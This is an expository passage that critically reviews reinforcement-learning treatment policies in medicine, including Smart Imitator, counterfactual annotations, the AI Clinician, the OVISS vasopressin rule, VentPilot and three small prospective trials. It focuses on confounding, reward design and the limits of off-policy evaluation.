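Copying only clinicians' good decisions would be better than copying all of them, if we could tell which were good. Some methods label every decision good if the patient survived and bad if the patient died. Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Smart Imitator* that survivors also receive some poor care, and they instead judge each decision by what happens at the next step.

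Their stricter sepsis rule labels a decision as poor if, at the next step, the organ-failure score has risen, lactate has risen to at least 4 mmol/L, and mean blood pressure is below 70 or above 80 mmHg. Another rule counts how many of these measures got worse, with slightly different thresholds, and labels a decision as poor if the count is above the average for similar patients. Comparing similar patients is fairer because very ill patients often get worse whatever doctors do.

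Smart Imitator then learns one policy from the decisions labelled poor and another from the rest. It mixes their recommendations in equal parts to create a third policy of intermediate quality. Finally, it fits a reward function that ranks the three policies in the expected order, and uses Q-learning to find a policy that maximises this reward.

Using records of 12,305 sepsis patients, Perera and colleagues estimated a death rate of 11.9% for the best version, compared with 14.8% for the best competing method and 21.4% for clinicians. They based these estimates on the share of recorded patients who died at each level of expected return. Patients with high expected returns tend to be healthier, so this approach could make a policy with overly optimistic values appear to save lives. In 1,601 patients with diabetes, they estimated that 58.2% would have high blood sugar at the end of treatment,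 compared with 73.6% under clinicians.

The example of the helpful treatment that appears to triple deaths shows the risk of judging decisions by outcomes. Of the 2,000 patients in the example, 1,395 survived. Only 39% of the survivors had been treated, compared with 50% of all patients, so an algorithm that copies survivors' care would give the treatment less often than clinicians did. Among those who died, 75% had been treated, so treatment would look typical of poor care.

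Recording severity would correct the direction of the error, but the algorithm would still learn very little by copying the decisions made for survivors. Clinicians treated 90% of all severely ill patients and 92% of those who survived. Half of severely ill patients die even with the right treatment, so a single outcome is weak evidence about a decision.

Judging treatments by the next step shortens the wait for an outcome but doesn't remove bias from hidden severity. A doctor who sees a patient starting to deteriorate may raise the vasopressor dose, and the patient may get worse anyway. Perera and colleagues say their design reduces bias from unobserved factors. But their labels depend on how patients change, which hidden severity also affects. Comparing similar patients helps only if the recorded measurements capture that severity.

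### Asking about treatments that patients didn't get

Clinicians can also say what they think would have happened under a different treatment. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, developed a way to use such judgments, called annotations, when scoring a policy.

Adding the annotations as extra patients gives the wrong answer. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of patient, one that always does well and one that always does badly, whatever the treatment. Every policy then has a value of 0.5. The records contain one patient of each kind, and an expert correctly says that the first would also have done well on another treatment. If researchers add this annotation as a third patient, two out of three do well and the estimate rises to 2/3.

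Tang and Wiens instead divide each patient's weight between the real outcome and the annotations, so that the mix of patients stays the same. If experts annotate every untaken action and all actions get equal weight, the estimate for a single decision is

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\,r_i+\sum_{a\neq a_i}\pi(a\mid s_i)\,g_i^{a}\Big]$$

where $r_i$ is the real outcome and $g_i^{a}$ is the expert's prediction for action $a$. If the predictions are right on average, so is the estimate, even for treatments that clinicians never gave. If they are wrong by $\epsilon(s,a)$ on average, the estimate is wrong by

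$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\big(1-\mu(a\mid s)\big)\,\epsilon(s,a)\Big]$$

The rarer a treatment is, the more the estimate depends on the experts, who may have little experience with it. In the vasopressor example, suppose again that 60% of patients would survive without the drug. If experts correctly predict this rate for the 195 patients who received the drug, the estimate is 61%, much closer to the truth than the 100% that importance sampling gives from the five who did not. If they predict 80%, the estimate is 80.5%.

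The question is much harder over a whole stay, because the expert must predict what would happen if the patient got a different treatment now and was then treated under the target policy, which may be unlike anything the expert has seen. Predicting what would happen under usual care afterwards is easier. Tang and Wiens tested both kinds of annotation on a sepsis simulator with outcomes from −1 to +1, and they also tried correcting the usual-care annotations with a model fitted to the records.

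| Annotations | Typical error in policy value | Rank correlation with true values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.60 |
| Assume the target policy afterwards | 0.013 | 0.995 |
| Assume usual care afterwards | 0.070 | 0.96 |
| Assume usual care, then corrected | 0.028 | 0.98 |

Random noise in the annotations did little damage, but the conditions were still favourable because the annotations came from the simulator rather than clinicians. Annotating every untaken action in the AI Clinician's records would take about 5.8 million judgments. Tang and Wiens suggest training a model on a smaller number of annotations to fill in the rest.

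Later work tries to protect against experts who are consistently wrong. In *CANDOR*, Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024) use a doubly robust estimate in which annotations help to predict outcomes, but only data from real patients correct the predictions. They prove that the estimate is right on average even with biased annotations, provided that coverage holds and the clinicians' probabilities are known. But researchers often use annotations to make up for missing coverage. If experts predict 80% survival without the drug, the five real patients who survived without it bring the estimate back up to 100%. If every patient had received the drug, the estimate would stay at 80% because there would be no data to correct the experts.

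Language models can supply annotations more cheaply than doctors. Mandyam and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 predict patients' potassium levels after different doses, using the MIMIC-IV database. With 100 of these annotations, their method had the lowest error of the methods compared, and the 2023 estimator had the highest. *APRIL* (Limaye, 2025) also found that language models' annotations improved most estimates on this database, but only up to a point. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), which divides a limited budget among several sources, recommends checking results for separate groups of patients, because unreliable annotations can make the worse policy look better.

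Whether annotations help with hidden confounding depends on what the annotator knows. In the example with unrecorded severity, 15% of the untreated patients died. A doctor or language model with only the database would predict that 15% of the treated patients would also have died without treatment, so the estimated death rate for treating no one would stay at 15%. Doctors who had seen the treated patients would know that most of them were severely ill. If they correctly predicted that 55% would have died without treatment, the estimate would be 35%, the true rate.

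## What have clinical studies of learned policies shown?

The first claim to attract wide attention was about the AI Clinician, a learned policy for treating sepsis. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues estimated its value with weighted importance sampling, which reweights recorded patients to imitate treatment under the new policy, and found it reliably higher than the value of the clinicians' own decisions. The policy tended to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor than patients had received. In records from other US hospitals, deaths were lowest among patients whose doses happened to match its advice. No doctor had yet followed that advice with a patient, so both results depended on how well past records could substitute for a trial.

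Other researchers soon questioned them. Gottesman and colleagues warned in 2019 that the estimated value of a sepsis policy could depend on a few dozen patients. That year, Jeter, Josef and colleagues published a critique titled *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* Frost and colleagues cite it for the concern that averaging readings over four hours can hide dangerous ones, such as the drop in blood pressure in the earlier example.

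A trial could have shown whether these objections mattered in practice. But only three of the 50 studies in Frost and colleagues' review, which covered 2016 to 2026, had tested a policy in a prospective human trial, and none of those tested the AI Clinician.

### Do patients do better when their care matches the policy?

Other studies have also compared patients by how closely their care matched a policy, which is an easy method to understand. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control* (2023) reports that patients waking from general anaesthesia had worse outcomes the more their ventilation differed from the policy's advice. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that blood sugar control was best when doctors' insulin doses were close to the recommended ones.

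This pattern can appear even if the dose makes no difference. Suppose that the records cannot tell three kinds of patient apart:

| Patients | Share of all patients | Dose from clinicians | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary course | 80% | Usual | 15% |
| Getting worse unexpectedly | 10% | Higher | 50% |
| Receiving comfort care | 10% | Lower | 70% |

Suppose a policy recommends the usual dose for everyone. Of the patients whose care matched it, 15% died, compared with 60% of the rest. If the dose has no effect, giving everyone the usual dose would leave the overall death rate at 24%. Yet plotting deaths against the gap between the actual and recommended doses still gives a V with its lowest point at zero, which looks like strong evidence for the policy.

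The policy in this example has learned only which dose is most common. Researchers can therefore check such a comparison by repeating it with a policy that only copies usual care. If patients whose treatment matches the copying policy also do better, the original result is little evidence of the learned policy's value. This check matters particularly for the insulin study because Wang and colleagues trained their policy partly to imitate doctors, so a large gap between its dose and the doctor's may often mean that the patient was unusual.

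Matching also depends on the length of a stay, as in importance sampling, and it can depend on the quality of care. A well-staffed unit might notice and treat shock sooner and also prevent more complications. If the policy recommends early treatment, the unit's patients will more often receive treatment that matches the policy, and they will survive more often, but another unit would not get the same results just by following the policy.

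Statistical adjustment can correct for these differences to the extent that they are recorded. A 2025 study of septic shock made a serious attempt at this.

### A rule for starting vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock with norepinephrine first. If blood pressure stays low, guidelines suggest considering a second drug, vasopressin, but randomised trials have given little guidance on when to start it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to look for the best time.

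The researchers trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. The only decision, made hourly for up to 120 hours, was whether to start vasopressin. They then examined the learned rule in 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. The table compares the rule with clinicians' practice, using medians at the time vasopressin was started.

| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
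| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since the onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Organ-failure score (SOFA, 0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule would nearly triple the number of patients on vasopressin, and most of the additional patients would be less ill than those who get it now.

Kalimouttou and colleagues compared deaths between hours when clinicians' choices matched the rule and hours when they did not. They weighted patients by the inverse of their probability of treatment to adjust for recorded differences. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of the patients in the external data died. If the odds ratio were the true effect of following the rule throughout, about 36% would have died, or five fewer per 100.

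However, few patients' care followed the rule throughout. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and who received it at some point, only 338 started it in the recommended hour. The rule never recommended vasopressin for 1,333 of the 10,217 external patients. Even if none of those 1,333 received the drug, care matched the rule throughout for at most about 16% of all patients. A strict version of weighted importance sampling could use only the patients whose care matched.

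The study used weighted importance sampling as a second test and estimated that the rule would earn 31 more points of reward than clinicians, with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. In the 628 California patients held out from training, the estimate was 15 points, with a 95% interval from −48 to 129.

These points are hard to convert into lives saved. *OVISS*, a critique on the intensive-care research review website The Bottom Line, gives the penalty for death as 20 points. With a death rate of 41%, preventing every death would remove an average penalty of about 8 points per patient. Yet Kalimouttou and colleagues report a gain of 29 points on the mortality part of the reward alone. That part may include points for each hour a patient survived, or the researchers may have rescaled it.

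### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46, which means that a hidden variable associated with both matching and death by a factor of 1.46 could explain the whole result. The same calculation for the weaker end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives an E-value of about 1.27, so a hidden variable with associations of that strength could make the result statistically insignificant.

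They describe the factor needed to create a false benefit as one that increases both the chance of following the rule and the chance of death by more than 45%. But such a factor would make the rule look worse than it is. To make the rule look better, it would have to raise one of these chances and lower the other.

Decisions to limit treatment fit that description. If a patient's family and doctors agree not to add more drugs, she will probably not receive vasopressin, so her care will differ from a rule that recommends it for 87% of patients. She is also likely to die. The study's listed variables do not include such decisions.

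Suppose that vasopressin makes no difference and 40% of patients without treatment limits die. If nobody whose care matches the rule has treatment limits, 40% of that group die. Now suppose that 10% of the other group have treatment limits, and 90% of those patients die. The death rate in the other group is then 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 90% = 45%, and the odds ratio is

$$\frac{0.40/0.60}{0.45/0.55}\approx 0.81$$

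This is the same as the study's result, although the rule in this example saves nobody. The calculation doesn't show that treatment limits explain the real result, since nobody knows how common such limits were in each group. There is probably also a bias in the other direction, because clinicians tend to reserve vasopressin for their sickest patients. Some of the patients who matched the rule by receiving it would therefore have had a poor outlook.

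The study also lacked information on the source of infection and on how quickly doctors dealt with it, for example by draining an abscess. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and suggest that early vasopressin may reflect greater vigilance and closer monitoring, which they list among the ways the rule might improve outcomes. But if patients did better because of vigilance, telling less vigilant doctors to start vasopressin earlier would not provide the same benefit.

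### What the checks could detect

The researchers ran two falsification tests, which are tests for an effect where there should be none. In one, they checked whether matching the rule predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours. It did not (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). This is weak evidence against confounding, because a hidden illness would increase deaths in odd and even hours alike. The test would probably show no effect even if hidden illness had badly distorted the main result.

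The other test replaced the learned rule with one that always starts vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock. Matching this rule was not associated with lower mortality either (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). This result is more informative, because if receiving vasopressin early were just a sign of a patient with better prospects, matching the two-hour rule should also have been associated with lower mortality. But clinicians who start the drug within two hours may be treating especially sick patients, which could cancel out a bias in the rule's favour.

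Simple rules for starting vasopressin based on lactate, norepinephrine dose or persistent low blood pressure were associated with significantly higher mortality than clinicians' decisions. This might be because starting vasopressin late is harmful, but confounding by indication would produce the same result, since under these rules patients get the drug when they are already very ill. The learned rule's advantage over these simple rules is therefore not clear evidence that it has found a better time to start.

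The kidney results are another reason for caution. Matching the rule was associated with less than half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis (odds ratio 0.47). According to The Bottom Line, earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths and little improvement in kidney problems. Those trials did not test this rule, so better timing could still help, but halving the odds would be surprising.

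The reported interval for the kidney result, 0.46 to 0.49, also seems too narrow. About 1,470 patients in the external data began kidney replacement therapy after the onset of shock. With that many cases, even an evenly balanced comparison should have an interval of roughly 0.42 to 0.52. The analysis may have counted multiple hours from the same patient as separate evidence.

The mortality result also depended on design choices. It was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 changed the odds ratio to 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). In the Pennsylvania data, adding information about hospitals and intensive-care units gave an odds ratio of 0.87 (interval 0.75 to 1.01). These estimates still suggest a benefit, but a doctor has no clinical reason to prefer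 the version of the rule that happened to reach significance.

### A reward that pays for short-term improvement

According to Hrishee Vaidya's critique, the reward gives one point for each hour a patient survives and subtracts 20 points if the patient dies. It adds three points if the patient's organ-failure score falls within the next six hours, and one point each for improvements in lactate, blood pressure and norepinephrine dose.

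Vaidya points out that, under the survival points alone, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44 hours. A patient who recovers quickly also earns fewer of these points than one who stays in shock for days and survives, because the record ends once the shock is over.

Vaidya also objects that the reward counts some improvements more than once. Suppose a patient's organ-failure score falls once and then stays at the lower level. The fall is within the next six hours at each of the six steps before it, so it can add 3 points six times. The total of 18 is almost as large as the penalty for death, so an algorithm that maximises this reward might choose a treatment that improves measurements sooner but does not save lives. It is therefore important that the researchers examined deaths separately from the reward.

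The training method, fitted Q-iteration, had no penalty for choosing actions that clinicians had never taken in a given state. As in the earlier examples of rare treatments, a few lucky outcomes could therefore influence the rule. Vaidya adds that the paper gives no figures for the accuracy of its model of clinicians' choices, on which the importance weights depend. The paper also does not report how many extreme weights the researchers cut off, and there may have been many because the rule so often differs from practice.

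Vaidya is a co-author of the insulin study by Frost and colleagues, so these two critical assessments of the field are not independent. The critique does support a real-world evaluation of OVISS in which a person checks the rule's advice for danger, preferably after the rule is updated with newer offline methods. Kalimouttou and colleagues likewise say that the rule needs randomised trials before doctors use it at the bedside.

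### Ventilator settings and days without a ventilator

In October 2026, researchers in South Korea and the United States published VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings. It learned from patient records and from intensive-care doctors' preferences. According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), a commentary by a researcher who works on similar methods, the study included 4,296 adults. The developers used data from 3,002 of them to build the system and data from the rest to evaluate it.

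After weighting, patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's advice had more ventilator-free days in both groups studied. The difference was 5.0 days among 283 patients at the Seoul hospital where the developers had done their internal validation, and 3.1 days among 1,011 patients at the Mayo Clinic.

Ventilator-free days combine survival with time off the ventilator. Researchers usually count the days a patient is alive and off the ventilator in the first four weeks, and give a patient who dies a score of zero. If survivors averaged 20 such days, a difference of 3.1 days could arise because the death rate was 15.5 percentage points lower in the group with closer matches, even if no survivor came off the ventilator any sooner. A few very sick patients whose doctors had to use unusual settings could therefore have a large effect on the comparison.

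Nonalgorithmic similarly notes that care may match an algorithm more often when a patient is easier to manage. VentPilot's developers also used fitted Q-evaluation, which gave VentPilot a higher score than the clinicians. That score is in units of the study's reward, so it does not confirm the gain in ventilator-free days. Like OVISS, the study compared patients whose doctors had made different choices for their own reasons. VentPilot's developers call for further clinical evaluation of its safety, usability and effects.

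Most research in the field stops at this stage or earlier. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 relied entirely on past data and two used a simulated environment. The 45 include OVISS and *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a single-centre retrospective simulation study of drugs that remove excess fluid from breathless patients.

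### Three trials with 36 patients

The three prospective trials were small and tested very different treatments.

| | Insulin for type 2 diabetes | Brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease | Rehabilitation after prostate surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Length | 5 days | Sessions of 5 to 20 minutes at monthly visits | 3 months |
| Comparison | First day with last day | Standard stimulation in the same patients | Before with after |
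| Main result | Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L | Stimulation used 20% to 55% less energy | Median leakage fell from 7 to 4 episodes a day |
| Source of training data | Routine hospital records | Random settings and earlier learned policies | Bladder diaries from 150 patients |

Only the insulin trial tested a policy that had learned from clinicians' routine treatment choices. Wang and colleagues used records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai, covering 119,941 days of treatment. They trained one model to predict how a patient's glucose would change and another to choose insulin doses. The second model learned partly by trial and error in simulations run with the first, and partly by imitating doctors.

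Researchers tested the system in stages before letting it influence care. In 40 past cases, its doses differed from those of an expert panel by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 units for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior ones. At a second hospital, blinded experts preferred the system's plan to the treating doctor's in about 65% of comparisons. These tests measure whether experts agree with the advice, so they would not reveal a mistake that the experts share.

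In the trial, doctors accepted 90.2% of the system's recommendations. Patients' glucose was in the target range 61.4% of the time on the first day and 85.5% on the last, a gain of nearly six hours a day. The time spent with low glucose barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%, and no patient had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

These results are encouraging for safety, though 16 patients over five days are too few to reveal uncommon harms. They do not show that the system controls glucose better than doctors, because the trial had no control group. The patients had been admitted specifically to get their glucose under control, and doctors adjusting insulin in the usual way would also expect it to fall over five days. Doctors also rejected about one recommendation in ten, so the trial tested the system and its supervisors together. Wang and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and recommend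 a large randomised trial.

### A better comparison, with easier data

*Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) compared a learned policy with standard stimulation in four patients who had electrodes in their brains to relieve symptoms such as tremor. Standard devices stimulate at a constant strength. The learned policy read the patient's brain signals and adjusted the strength every two seconds, up to the level that clinicians had set.

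The researchers tested two to four policies each trial day, with a session of standard stimulation between policies. Both the full policy and a smaller version that needed less computing power used significantly less energy than standard stimulation in all four patients, which could make the device's battery last longer. Most measures of symptoms, brain signals and patient satisfaction showed no statistically significant difference from standard stimulation.

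Gao and colleagues interpret this as equal control of symptoms, but a small trial can easily miss a real difference. The learned policies ran for a total of about 15 hours across the four patients. Most measures changed significantly when the researchers switched stimulation off for short sessions, so the tests could detect a complete loss of treatment, but they may not have been able to detect a modest loss. The sessions were also too short to show how patients would do at home over weeks or months.

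The trial's data collection avoided the main problems of learning from hospital records. At first, a program chose stimulation strengths at random within limits that were safe and acceptable to the patient. Later, learned policies chose them using only recorded brain signals. The data therefore covered a wide range of settings, and no clinician's unrecorded impressions had influenced the choices. After each visit, the researchers added the new results to the data and retrained the policies, so a poor result could lower the estimate for an overrated setting.

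Gao and colleagues also compared their off-policy estimates with the results of using the policies on patients, and they report that their method estimated and ranked those results accurately. Studies of past hospital records lack this kind of check. But the settings in their data were chosen at random, so their success is little reason to trust similar estimates when doctors chose the treatments.

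### Improvement without a control group

*Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of the three trials, tested an app for men with urinary incontinence after prostate surgery. The app adjusted each man's schedule for drinking, urinating and pelvic-floor exercises. Clinicians reviewed uncertain recommendations and could set limits for individual patients.

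The men used the app about five times a day. Their median leakage in a one-hour test fell from 8.5 to 3.5 grams, and their median symptom score improved from 14 to 9 on a scale where 21 is worst. Patients would notice these improvements, unlike the energy saving in the Parkinson's trial.

The men might have improved anyway. Incontinence after this operation typically lasts 3 to 12 months. Eleven of the 16 men joined within three months of surgery, and the other five joined between three and six months after it. The trial then followed them for three months, and many could expect to recover in that time. Pelvic-floor exercises also help without reinforcement learning, so even a comparison with untreated men would not show whether the algorithm's adjustments mattered. Testing that would require a group using the same app with a fixed programme.

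The policy's reward was based on whether men completed their exercises, kept using the app and avoided sudden changes in routine, rather than on leakage itself. Fan and colleagues chose this reward for safety and because leakage responds slowly to training. They describe the trial as exploratory and draw no conclusion about whether the app caused the improvement.

### What a larger trial would need to measure

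None of the three trials randomly assigned patients to a learned policy or usual care and then compared their health. Such a trial of OVISS would need about 1,500 patients in each group to detect a fall in mortality from 41% to 36% with 80% power, and more if doctors often overruled the advice or if usual care already matched it.

*Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)*, a 2026 protocol, describes an international, prospective study of an AI system that recommends ventilator settings for intensive-care patients who need a ventilator for more than 24 hours. The study's main outcome is how much of the time clinicians' settings match the system's recommendations. Even in a large study, this outcome would not show whether the recommendations help patients.

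Low agreement would not show whether the doctors or the system had chosen better settings. High agreement would suggest that the advice is acceptable, but also that following it would change little. The researchers will also record ventilator-free days and patients' quality of life. Because the study is observational, comparing those outcomes between patients with more and less agreement would raise the same difficulty as in the VentPilot study.
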